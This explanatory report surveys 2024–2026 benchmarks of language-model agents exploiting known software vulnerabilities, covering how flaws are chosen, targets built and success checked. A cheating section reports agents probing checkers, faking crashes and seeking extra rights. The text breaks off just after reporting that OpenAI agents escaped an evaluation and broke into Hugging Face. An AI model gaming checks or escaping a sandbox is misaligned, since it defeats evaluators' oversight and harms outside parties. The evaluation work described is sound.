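# Measuring How Well and How Fast Language Models Exploit Known Software Vulnerabilities

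## What these tests measure and which studies they rest on

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can operate a computer when given access to a command line. They can scan a machine, write and run a program, and try something else if it fails. Since 2024, researchers have measured whether models can use this ability to break into software through publicly known flaws. They test each model on the same flaws, using the researchers' own isolated machines, and record how many flaws it exploits and how long each success takes.

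OpenAI used such benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule), together with assessments by human experts, when it placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the company's rules, that level calls for stronger safeguards before release. Defenders can also use these tests, since, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym*, trying to exploit a flaw helps to show how severe it is and which patches should come first.

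### The terms, on one imagined server

A small firm might run a website, a mail service and a photo gallery on its only server. The gallery might have a mistake in the code that opens image files, so that a certain kind of damaged photo makes the gallery misbehave. The mistake is a vulnerability if an attacker can take advantage of it.

The flaw is a zero-day while the gallery's makers don't know about it. After a researcher reports it, the makers publish a patch, and the flaw gets its own number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Both the entry and the flaw itself are called a CVE. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists a description and a severity score of up to 10. The flaw is now an N-day, or one-day, which means a vulnerability that has been disclosed and usually has a patch available. It stays open on each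 server until the owner installs the patch, which the firm in the example has not yet done. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call this interval the patch gap in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*.

Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same flaws in a "zero-day setting" and a "one-day setting". The only difference was that the model received a description of the flaw in the one-day setting. All the flaws had been public since May or June 2024, so by the definition above they are all N-days. A "zero-day" result in a table may therefore mean either that the software's makers did not know about the flaw or only that the model was not told about it.

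Suppose somebody sends the gallery a damaged photo and the program stops. The photo is a proof-of-concept crash, because it triggers the vulnerability but gives the sender no control. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability to gain something forbidden. In this example, it would be a photo that makes the server run the sender's commands and so opens the firm's customer files. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reachable or reproducible, but leaves open whether an attacker could use it to do harm. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divide the range between the two into 16 separate capabilities, from executing the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Zhu and colleagues, however, call their complete reference attacks proofs of concept, so a claim that a model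 "produced a proof of concept" can mean either a crash or a working exploit.

Researchers run these tests on a sealed copy of the firm's machine, usually in a container or a virtual machine that they can throw away afterwards. The attacker is an agent, a language model that acts repeatedly through tools and reads the results. The model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs its commands. In the example, the model writes a command that lists the programs on the server. The scaffold runs the command and returns the list, the model picks out the gallery, and the loop begins again. Every score in this field therefore describes a model inside a particular scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in another.

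A run is one attempt by one model at one target, from a clean start. The researchers restore the target between runs so that a file left behind by one attempt cannot help the next. A run that has not succeeded ends when it reaches its limit, which may be set in time, money, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or turns. Lee and Brumley define a turn as one round of model thinking plus one tool call. The checker determines whether the run succeeded. On the imagined server, the researchers could hide a random password in a file that the gallery has no permission to open, and the checker would count the run as a success if the agent submitted that password.

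The models are either open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can use it only through the owner's service. This difference matters for tests of attack ability because the owner of a closed model can monitor its use, block requests or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

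### Why success and speed belong together

A set of runs yields two basic measurements. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed. The time to compromise is the time from the start of a run to the first verified success. Ranking models by only one of these can mislead, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose ten servers like the firm's each have a different N-day, and two models start work on them when the patches come out. Model A can break into two of the servers, taking ten minutes for each. Model B can break into eight, taking twenty hours for each. If the owners install every patch within twelve hours, model A still gets into two servers and model B gets into none. If they patch once a month, model A gets into two and model B into eight. Which model poses the greater risk depends on how quickly the owners patch as much as on the models, and neither success rate nor speed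 alone is enough to determine it.

The number of successes also depends on the time limit, which the count alone doesn't show. With a one-hour limit, model A has two successes and model B has none, but with a one-day limit, model B has eight and model A still has two. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only one of them would misjudge at least one model.

Average time to compromise has a different fault, because it leaves out failures. If model B instead breaks the two easy servers in ten minutes each, as model A does, and the other six in twenty hours each, it matches model A on the easy servers and beats it on the other six. Yet model B's average is about fifteen hours, against ten minutes for model A, because it includes the hard targets that model A never broke. Any published average of this kind should come with the number of successes, and preferably the time for each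 target.

### From single demonstrations to large comparisons

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten models on 15 public flaws. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited any, and it rarely succeeded without the CVE description, so the study in effect demonstrated what one model could do. Most early work was on this scale. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found a median of three models and 15 tasks. CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues released in 2025, has 40 critical flaws in web applications, an automatic checker, and a reference exploit for each flaw to prove that an attack was possible. Each flaw took between 5 and 24 hours of human work, which may help explain why such collections stayed small. The large comparisons date from May and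 June 2026.

### The main studies

Five studies from those two months supply most of the evidence, and their authors spent their effort in very different places.

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues tested seven models on a broad set of 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each model attempted each task once, for 6,286 runs in all. Totalling results over so many tasks removes much of the effect of luck, but a single run gives little evidence about whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

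*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) took the opposite approach, running four models against one server a hundred times each. The server has three weak services: a practice web shop with a deliberate vulnerability, a remote login with a guessable password, and a file service that allows anonymous access. None of these is a catalogued CVE, so the study is included here as evidence of how much results vary from run to run, not of how many known flaws a model can exploit.

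Lee and Brumley chose a small number of hard targets, 41 bugs in V8 with the engine's normal defences switched on. They used a 16-step scale to record how far each failed run got. Every model ran in a plain scaffold and again in the same scaffold with extra prompts during the run. One model, GPT-5.5, also ran in its maker's own tool. They call each of these conditions an arm. Each model had three runs per bug in each of its arms, for a total of 2,337 runs.

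The imagined server most resembles the targets in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The group, from Fudan University and partner institutions, put each vulnerable program on a server beside one or three programs without known flaws. The agent receives little more than the server's network address and must find the vulnerable program. Eleven of the 19 models tested are open-weight, more than in any of the other four studies. The headline figure is 300 servers, but the group built ten around each of 30 CVEs. Familiarity with one flaw can therefore add up to ten servers to a model's score, so for most purposes the sample size is closer to 30 than to 300.

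Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, started from patches, as an attacker would on the day a patch is released. They used 18 patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, and asked the models first to cause a crash and then to produce an exploit. They tested only Anthropic's models, so the study can show change from one Claude model to the next but cannot rank them against other companies' models.

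| Study | Date | Targets | Models | Runs per target, for each model | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ExploitGym) | May 2026 | 898 tasks: ordinary programs, V8, Linux kernel | 7 | 1 | 2 hours |
| Lee and Brumley (ExploitBench) | May 2026 | 41 V8 bugs | 9 | 3 in each arm | 300 turns |
| Erdem | May 2026 | 1 server with three weak services | 4 | 100 | 25 iterations of the command loop |
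| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | June 2026 | 18 patches | 6 | 3; 50 in a follow-up on crashes with three models | 3 million tokens |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | June 2026 | 21 patches | 4 named in the results | 3 | None stated |
| Luo and colleagues | June 2026 | 300 servers built around 30 CVEs | 19 | 3 | 40 minutes or 40 steps, given as examples |

Two entries in the last column are less certain than the others, and anyone repeating those experiments would need to ask the researchers for the exact limits. Luo and colleagues introduce their 40 minutes and 40 steps with "e.g.", so it is unclear whether every run had the same limit. Xiao and colleagues report hours and costs for the Windows runs but don't say when a run had to stop.

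Some of the results in these comparisons come from Anthropic testing its own models. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, state that the company ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Anthropic also ran two of the seven models tested on ExploitGym. Self-testing is hard to avoid when a model is not on public sale, as was the case with one of Anthropic's. The ExploitGym paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as the academics who designed the benchmark.

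The models tested in these studies were soon outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 lists scores for newer models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, including a score of 100% on ExploitBench. ExploitBench can no longer distinguish a model with that score from a stronger one. OpenAI was also concerned that exposure to the older flaws might have affected the results, so it built an internal version of ExploitBench from 20 more recently disclosed V8 vulnerabilities.

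## Choosing the vulnerabilities and building the targets

To compare models on known flaws, a team must turn catalogue entries into machines that an agent can attack. It sets rules for choosing flaws, reproduces each flaw, freezes the software versions, confirms that an attack is possible, and makes sure the target returns to its original state after every run. The team should set the rules before it runs any model, because researchers who have seen results can unintentionally choose flaws that suit one model.

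### Rules for choosing the flaws

For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept critical ones, with severity scores of at least 9.0. The software had to be a free, open-source web application, the flaw could not depend on a single platform such as Windows, and the researchers had to be able to reproduce it.

A fixed window leaves researchers little freedom to pick flaws that favour a model, and another team can apply the same rules to a later six-week period. But requiring researchers to reproduce each flaw is likely to skew the set towards easier ones. Whether they succeed depends partly on their skill and patience, and the flaws they fail to reproduce are probably harder than average for models too. Readers can judge the size of this skew only if the researchers list which flaws they dropped and why.

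The choice of vulnerabilities can also directly favour one model. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) built a system in which a language model reads a CVE entry, sets up the vulnerable software and writes an exploit for it. To compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with other models, they picked ten CVEs that GPT-4o had solved in few iterations, expecting these easier flaws to help the other models. They used GPT-4o's output as the reference for judging the rest. GPT-4o was the only model to complete every step, but that was the likely result because it had already solved all ten. The comparison therefore can't establish whether GPT-4o was the best of the group.

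The results of Wang and colleagues indicate how large this effect can be. Of their 898 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, including 91 that both solved. A smaller benchmark made only from the tasks one model solved would rank that model first if both were scored on the same runs. On GPT-5.5's 120 tasks, GPT-5.5 would score 100% and Mythos Preview 76%. On Mythos Preview's 157 tasks, Mythos Preview would score 100% and GPT-5.5 58%.

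A milder version of the problem arises when a team uses a trial run to remove targets that seem broken or hopeless. If the trial uses one of the models being compared, the choice of remaining targets can favor that model. A model from outside the comparison is a better choice, though any compared models closely related to it may still benefit.

Readers often can't look for these problems because they don't know which flaws the researchers used. Of six testbeds that research teams had built themselves, Happe and Cito found one that was public and two that others could rebuild from the listed CVEs. The documentation of the other three gave only broad categories, such as classes of attack.

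### From catalogue entry to working target

Reproducing a flaw means installing the right version of the software, configuring it so that the flaw is reachable, and triggering it. Zhu and colleagues followed the published attack where there was one, and otherwise worked from the description and the patch. Each flaw took them 5 to 24 person-hours. At that rate, a set of 40 needs 200 to 960 person-hours. One target may need separate containers for the web application, its database, and sometimes a simulated user for the attack to deceive.

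A language model can do some of this work. Lotfi and colleagues reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs with their system, averaging under five minutes per success. For some of these flaws, however, the expected effect was only a crash or an overloaded processor. The 31 failures included the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, for which the system could not set up the environment. Automation also brings back the selection problem. If a model builds the targets, the flaws it can't handle never enter the set, which gives that model an advantage in any comparison using those targets.

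Catalogue entries and version numbers are unreliable evidence of whether a target is vulnerable and how to exploit it. Lotfi and colleagues describe a flaw in sudo, the program that lets Linux users run commands as an administrator. Debian, a version of Linux, supplied a copy whose version number fell within the vulnerable range, but Debian's maintainers had already added the fix without updating to the newer version number. A correct exploit therefore failed until the researchers installed a vulnerable version directly from sudo's developers. In another case, according to the CVE entry, a video of 346 frames would trigger a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. It did not, and the published demonstration used 519 frames. If these had been benchmark targets, every model would have failed on them, and the flaws would have seemed hard to exploit.

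Once the target works, the team has to keep it from changing. Lee and Brumley froze the exact version of Debian underneath each ExploitBench target, taking its packages from an archive that preserves them as they stood on a given date. They also froze V8's source code and its dependencies as of the date of the original experiment. They did this because targets in earlier collections had become hard to rebuild faithfully as the software underneath them changed. After such a change, an exploit may stop working, or the flaw may show up differently. A model tested in December could then face a different problem from one tested in May, even though the target had the same name. Storing the frozen ExploitBench targets takes about 80 gigabytes each.

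The next step is to confirm that the flaw is exploitable on the frozen target, which a crash alone does not show. The strongest evidence is a reference exploit that works on the exact target the models will face. CVE-Bench has one for every flaw. ExploitGym does not, because exploits of this kind are so hard to write, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of its tasks may be impossible. Across all their experiments, including some longer runs, models solved 239 tasks, so at least that many are possible, but the true number is unknown. Impossible tasks have little effect on a ranking, because every model faces the same ones. However, Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898, or 17%, could be a much larger share of the tasks that can be solved.

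A target can also have an easier way in than the one the researchers intended. CVE-Bench includes a payroll program with a flaw in the page that lists payroll items. The agent AutoGPT received a description of that flaw but broke in through another in the login form, which Zhu and colleagues judged easier to find and exploit. A team can look for such openings while building the target, and the checker can test for them again after each run.

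Researchers have to restore the target after every run because an attack can damage it. In CVE-Bench, for example, the permitted attacks include altering the database and making the website stop responding. Without a reset, the next model might get credit for damage caused by an earlier one, or have nothing left to attack. The agent's own machine must also be reset, because it may hold notes, downloaded tools or a half-finished exploit from the previous run. Luo and colleagues delete both the agent's container and the target's after each run and start the next run with new ones.

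### The Fudan servers

Luo and colleagues, the Fudan group, put more effort than most into making a target look like an ordinary server. From CVEs dated 2015 to 2025, they chose flaws in free, open-source software that they could reproduce and that allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run commands on the server over a network. The final set has 30 flaws, including two each from seven programs, among them the databases Redis and CouchDB. Many more than 30 CVEs from those years almost certainly meet the stated criteria, so the criteria don't explain why these 30 were chosen. This is less of a concern for CVE-Bench, which drew its CVEs from a six-week window.

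The researchers chose the secure services that ran beside each vulnerable program from a pool of 14, all in their latest stable versions. Internet scans had shown these services to be the most common, and they include a mail server, several databases and the usual programs for remote login and file transfer. To build a server, the researchers installed the vulnerable program, removed from the pool any service that needed the same network port, and picked one or three of the rest at random. They picked again if the services would not run together or repeated an earlier combination. For each CVE, they built five servers with one secure service and five with three.

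The extra services made little difference on average. Across the 19 models, the mean success rate was about 39% on servers with one secure service and 36% on servers with three. (The paper's figure of 7.3% is the relative drop; the difference is less than three percentage points.) Agents wasted time attacking the secure services, more often when there were three, but most models that could exploit a flaw could also find it among four programs. Some weaker models had larger drops. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 29.3% to 17.3%, so testing it only on the simpler servers would have overstated its performance on the busier ones.

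Three extra services still add only a little clutter, and "secure" here means only that nobody had published a way to break into them. Luo and colleagues count a run as successful when the agent gains command-line access to the server through any program. As researchers publish new flaws, some of the 14 services will no longer count as secure. Anyone who reuses the frozen servers a year or two later should first check them against the catalogue.

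### What the models may have seen before

Developers collect a model's training text up to a date called the training cutoff. If an exploit was on the web before then, the model may be recalling an attack that it could not have worked out itself. This is a serious problem when the score is supposed to predict how the model would handle new flaws. It matters less when measuring what an attacker could do with the model today, because the attacker also benefits from the model's memory. The Fudan set has this problem because its oldest CVEs have been public for more than a decade.

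One remedy is to choose flaws disclosed after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. A flaw disclosed in March is new to a model with a January cutoff but may be familiar to one with a June cutoff, which would give the newer model an advantage unrelated to skill. Flaws disclosed after the cutoff can provide good evidence of skill. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 bug reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. The model started with five lines of code that crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and developed them into a working exploit for the normal version, though with several of the browser's defences switched off. It is unlikely to have succeeded by recalling a published solution.

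Even when a flaw became public after the model's training cutoff, the agent's tools may contain an exploit for it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025. On the Fudan servers, it exploited a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, that became public on 7 April 2025. It had no web access, but Luo and colleagues had given every agent Metasploit, a standard toolkit for security testers that included a ready-made exploit for the Langflow flaw. Gemini identified the program on the server, searched the toolkit for its name and ran what it found. Luo and colleagues describe the flaw as unknown to the model, which is fair, but the agent as a whole already had an exploit for it. The run is therefore evidence that Gemini can find and operate the right tool, but it is little evidence of whether Gemini could write an exploit for a new flaw.

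Gaps in the toolkit could also hurt a model's results. Agents failed on a 2023 flaw in Apache OFBiz, a business management program, even though it was much older than the one in Langflow. Luo and colleagues attribute this failure to Metasploit's lack of an exploit for the flaw, and 46% of all failures to inadequate tools. On these servers, the contents of the toolkit may matter more than the date of disclosure. A team that wants to measure how well models write exploits could remove the ready-made ones for its chosen CVEs, or keep them and report results separately for flaws that the toolkit covers and flaws that it doesn't.

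Another approach is to rewrite the target so that memory is less useful. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, took five programs from SEED Labs, a public collection of security exercises for students, and renamed all their variables and functions to labels such as "var1" and "function1", leaving the flaws unchanged. They tested five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Some models solved two of the original exercises, but none solved any of the renamed versions. Dolphin-Mistral, a small open-weight model, did best on the originals and made far more mistakes on the renamed programs, which led Jin and colleagues to suspect that it had trained on the course materials. They also suggested that models rely on meaningful names to understand code, and their experiment did not separate the two explanations. One way to do so would be to rename the code in programs written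 after the models' training cutoff, where memory of the originals can't be the cause of a drop. The models tested are long out of date, so the results don't show what current models can do, but the method is still useful.

Lee and Brumley accepted that models may have read about their bugs, all of which date from 2024 or later, and tried to prevent them from succeeding by copying. They instruct the model to ignore anything it thinks it knows about a CVE, but this is a weak safeguard because nobody can verify that the model has obeyed. Their checker is a stronger safeguard. It runs each submission several times and changes the arrangement of memory each time, so a fixed memory address copied from an article or an earlier attempt fails. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses in the runs with the plain scaffold, and none earned credit. From the transcripts, they concluded that models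 were drawing on general techniques, as a human specialist would, although they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. A model could presumably still pass if it had memorised an exploit that works out the addresses afresh each time.

### Defences on or off

A team building targets has to decide whether to leave on the defences that modern systems use to make unpatched flaws harder to exploit. Address randomisation loads a program into a different part of memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value that reveals when something has overwritten the memory next to it. V8's heap sandbox is meant to confine the damage from a bug to one region of memory.

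Wang and colleagues switched the defences off for their main results, then turned them on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

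The defences stopped most of the exploits and changed how the models compared. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without the defences and more than twice as many with them. The four weakest models each had between 4 and 15 successes with the defences off, enough to rank them roughly, but none succeeded with the defences on. Testing without defences is therefore more useful for comparing weaker models, while adding them separates the strongest models better and comes closer to what a real attacker would face.

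Lee and Brumley kept V8's defences on throughout, arguing that switching them off changes the ability under test. As a result, none of the eight publicly available models used any of the 41 bugs to run its own code in the plain scaffold. All eight would have tied on a pass-or-fail score, so the researchers could tell them apart only by the benchmark's scale of partial progress. A team that expects few complete successes will need a similar scale or easier targets.

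The fall from 157 to 45 probably overstates the effect of the defences. Each model had one attempt at each task, and some of its successes must have involved luck, so some solved tasks would fail on a second attempt even against an unchanged target. To find out how many, Wang and colleagues would have had to repeat the solved tasks with the defences still off and compare the results with the repeats that had the defences on. That would have taken 369 more runs, about 6% of the number in the main experiment.

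## Deciding what counts as success and checking it

Once a target works and resets cleanly, the researchers must choose what counts as a successful run. On the imagined server, they could require the agent to reach the faulty image code, crash the gallery, open a private file or run commands on the machine. This choice can change the same model's score from nearly 100% to zero.

### From reaching the flaw to running code

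ExploitBench shows this effect directly. Lee and Brumley sort its 16 capabilities into five tiers, from 5 (easiest) to 1 (hardest).

| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its submission executes the function, and the exact lines, that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | Its submission makes the vulnerable version misbehave, for example by crashing, when the patched version does not |
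| 3 | 4 | It can locate, forge, read and change data inside the region of memory that V8's heap sandbox encloses |
| 2 | 5 | It can find, read and change memory outside that region |
| 1 | 2 | It can divert the program from its normal course, and finally run its own code |

The next table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in the plain scaffold. A bug counts if any of the model's three runs reached the stage.

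| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
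| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the flawed code was easy because the agents had the patch, which points to the faulty lines. If success means triggering the bug, GPT-5.5 leads the eight publicly available models with 27. If it means gaining control inside the sandbox, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads them with 16. If it requires running code, all eight tie at zero and Mythos Preview has 18. Somebody could truthfully report from these runs that public models reach nearly every known V8 flaw, or that they exploit none.

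GPT-5.5, a public model, did run its own code once, on one bug, in a different arm of the study where it worked in Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool. In the plain scaffold, one of its runs on the same bug reached every capability except the last.

A benchmark that counts only crashes as partial progress toward an exploit can miss progress on some bugs. For example, some V8 bugs are in the compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code while a program is running. These bugs make the compiler produce wrong code, but Lee and Brumley found that they rarely cause a crash.

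The research group Epoch AI summarizes partial progress in its chart of ExploitBench results as the average share of the 16 capabilities reached. This average gives every capability the same weight. Suppose one model reaches all nine capabilities in the three lowest tiers on every bug and never gets further, while another reaches all 16 on half the bugs and none on the rest. The first model averages 56% and the second 50%, although only the second has run its own code on any target. The average is useful for tracking weaker models, but it should be reported with the number of complete exploits.

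The best criterion for success depends on what the score is for. A defender with a queue of bug reports may want to record every stage an agent reaches, since a flaw that an agent can use to execute code should be patched before one it can only use to crash the program. For comparing attack ability, the safer main measure is whether the agent runs code or gains something else forbidden, because this avoids arguments about how close a crash is to an attack. Wang and colleagues chose code execution for ExploitGym and acknowledge that this leaves out partial progress.

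### Checks that run the attack

An agent's report of success is poor evidence, because the model may be mistaken. The simplest independent check is whether the agent can produce a random secret, like the hidden password on the imagined server. In ExploitGym the secret is a string called a flag, which the agent can read only by running code with rights it should not have. (Lee and Brumley instead use "flag" for their 16 capabilities.) The same method works for ordinary programs, browsers and kernels. It fails if the agent can guess or calculate the string, and it doesn't show how the agent got in.

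Lee and Brumley wanted a narrower test. They object that an agent attacking V8 could obtain ExploitGym's flag by routes that would not work against a real browser, such as a feature meant only for debugging. Their checker gives the exploit a random string and requires it to make the operating system record that string in a way that ordinary JavaScript cannot. However, this check works only for V8, and it rejects some exploits that run code but finish by another route.

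Researchers can check whether a submission's success depends on a particular flaw by running it on both the vulnerable version and the patched one. For ExploitBench's crash capability, the vulnerable version must crash and the patched version must finish normally. If both crash, the agent has probably found some other bug. The comparison could also help with complete exploits, since an exploit that still works after the patch can't have needed the flaw. If the exploit stops working, the result is harder to interpret, because the patch may have moved something in memory that the exploit relied on.

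The checker should also repeat the attack on a fresh copy of the target, in case the agent has altered the one it was working on. In ExploitBench, agents can change and rebuild their own copy of V8, but the checker uses untouched copies. It tests each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, an exploit that works half the time has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing. But agents can submit as often as their turns allow, and they keep credit for any capability they have earned. With ten submissions, the same exploit's chance of passing at least once would be about 74%. A team that wants to credit only reliable exploits could limit the number of submissions or retest the final one.

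### Grading the text of an exploit

Building targets and checkers is slow, and having a language model read and score each exploit avoids that work. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models this way on 68 CVEs. Each model wrote an exploit from a description of the flaw and related material. GPT-5.2 then compared the text with a published exploit and scored it on eight criteria, worth 26 points in total. The scoring did not involve running the exploits.

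Only ten of the 26 points are for targeting the right flaw and working reliably, while the other 16 are for qualities such as avoiding side effects, clear logic and good documentation. On flaws that allow remote code execution, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model averaged 6.6 points, including 1.9 for safety and only 0.8 for targeting the right flaw. Because an exploit that does nothing is also very safe, part of a score like this may have little to do with the ability to attack.

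GPT-5.2, the judge, was also one of the 17 models compared. Its scores put it second on those flaws, with an average of 16.1, behind OpenAI's older o3 at 17.0. That ranking may be accurate, but a judge from outside the comparison would have avoided doubts about self-scoring. Chen and colleagues had first tried o3 as the judge but found that it became inconsistent as the instructions grew longer and more detailed.

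The paper lists running the exploits on sealed machines as future work. Rubric scores can still help sort drafts or show which part of a task a model handles badly. Until someone has compared these scores with actual runs on the same flaws, they don't belong in a table beside success rates.

### When the agent gets in another way

ExploitGym's agents often captured the flag without using the vulnerability they had been given. Wang and colleagues therefore also require that the exploit use the assigned vulnerability. Another AI agent judges whether it did by reading the exploit and the record of the run.

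| Model | Flags captured | Captured with the assigned flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

In 206 of the 575 captures (36%), the agent used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually it had found a more powerful flaw close to the assigned one while studying it. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for a new one. Mythos Preview has 8% more successes than GPT-5.5 if every flag counts, and 31% more if only flags captured through the assigned flaw count.

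There is a good case for counting every flag. An attacker doesn't care which flaw opens the server, and finding an unlisted one is arguably more impressive. When the assigned flaw can't be exploited, the agent can only succeed by another route. If the purpose is to learn whether an agent can break into a server, as in the Fudan study, any successful break-in should count.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the stricter count. Real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the assigned one, and a model may already know about flaws in older versions. If one agent exploits an easier flaw while another works on the assigned one, they are no longer doing the same task. Defenders also need evidence about a particular flaw to judge how dangerous it is.

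For a comparison on known flaws, the stricter count is the better main figure to report, but it can understate what a model is able to do. An agent that took a shortcut may have stopped once it had the flag, and might have exploited the assigned flaw if it had kept going. GPT-5.5's 90 captures by other routes are therefore closer to unknown results than to failures. Without shortcuts, it could have succeeded anywhere from 120 to 210 times, and readers can see that range only if the researchers publish both counts. Where possible, the team could close the shortcut and run the task again.

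### How far to trust the judge

The stricter count depends on the judge being right. To test this, two ExploitGym researchers independently examined 59 runs and decided whether each exploit used the assigned flaw. They excluded one run that both were unsure about. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, agreed with the researchers on all 58 remaining runs. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, agreed on 56. In the other two, it wrongly accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug.

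This is strong agreement, but on a small sample. A judge with a 5% error rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 58 cases. For five of the seven models, Wang and colleagues used both judges on every captured flag, 313 in all, and had people settle the 19 disagreements. But Claude Code was the only judge for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so a Claude model was assessing runs by other Claude models.

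That arrangement is a weakness, but it probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead. In the test, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug (7%). At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. Even if Claude had wrongly accepted a quarter of such exploits, about 23 of the successes would be mistakes, leaving Mythos Preview with 134 against GPT-5.5's 120.

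*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about automatic checks, arguing that a single executable test, such as whether a flag matches, can determine success in cybersecurity tasks. That is true when any way in counts, but ExploitGym's 206 other captures show why such a test is not enough to measure whether a model exploited a particular flaw.

Benchmarks also change after their release. Fan and colleagues, for example, used version 2.1 of CVE-Bench. A correction to a checker can raise or lower a model's score even though the model has not changed, so published results should name the benchmark version. Researchers who keep the final exploits and run records can rescore old results after a correction without repeating the runs.

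### Cheating

An agent can also get undeserved credit by attacking the checker. In early prototypes of ExploitBench, a submission could read the checker's secrets from the disk, or fake a crash by exiting with the same code as a real one. Lee and Brumley fixed both flaws. They also send results through a separate channel, so printing the expected answer doesn't help an agent.

Lee and Brumley used a program to search the records of 615 completed runs for fixed warning signs. It found 19 cases of agents trying to inspect the checker or gain extra rights on their machine, and two of agents trying to write outside their own folder. Some of these may have been innocent, such as attempts to install software as an administrator. None of the attempts earned credit. Because such a search finds only the signs its designers thought of, Lee and Brumley also read a selection of records by hand. A team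 doing the same should remove the models' names first, so that reviewers aren't more suspicious of one model than another.

Internet access makes cheating easier because agents can look up published exploits for many known flaws. ExploitGym blocks nearly all outside connections but lets agents install software packages from approved sources. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that an exception of this kind can allow considerable damage.

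### The July 2026 incident

That month, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified the evaluation as ExploitGym. In the following weeks, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) gave detailed accounts that also identified it as ExploitGym. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

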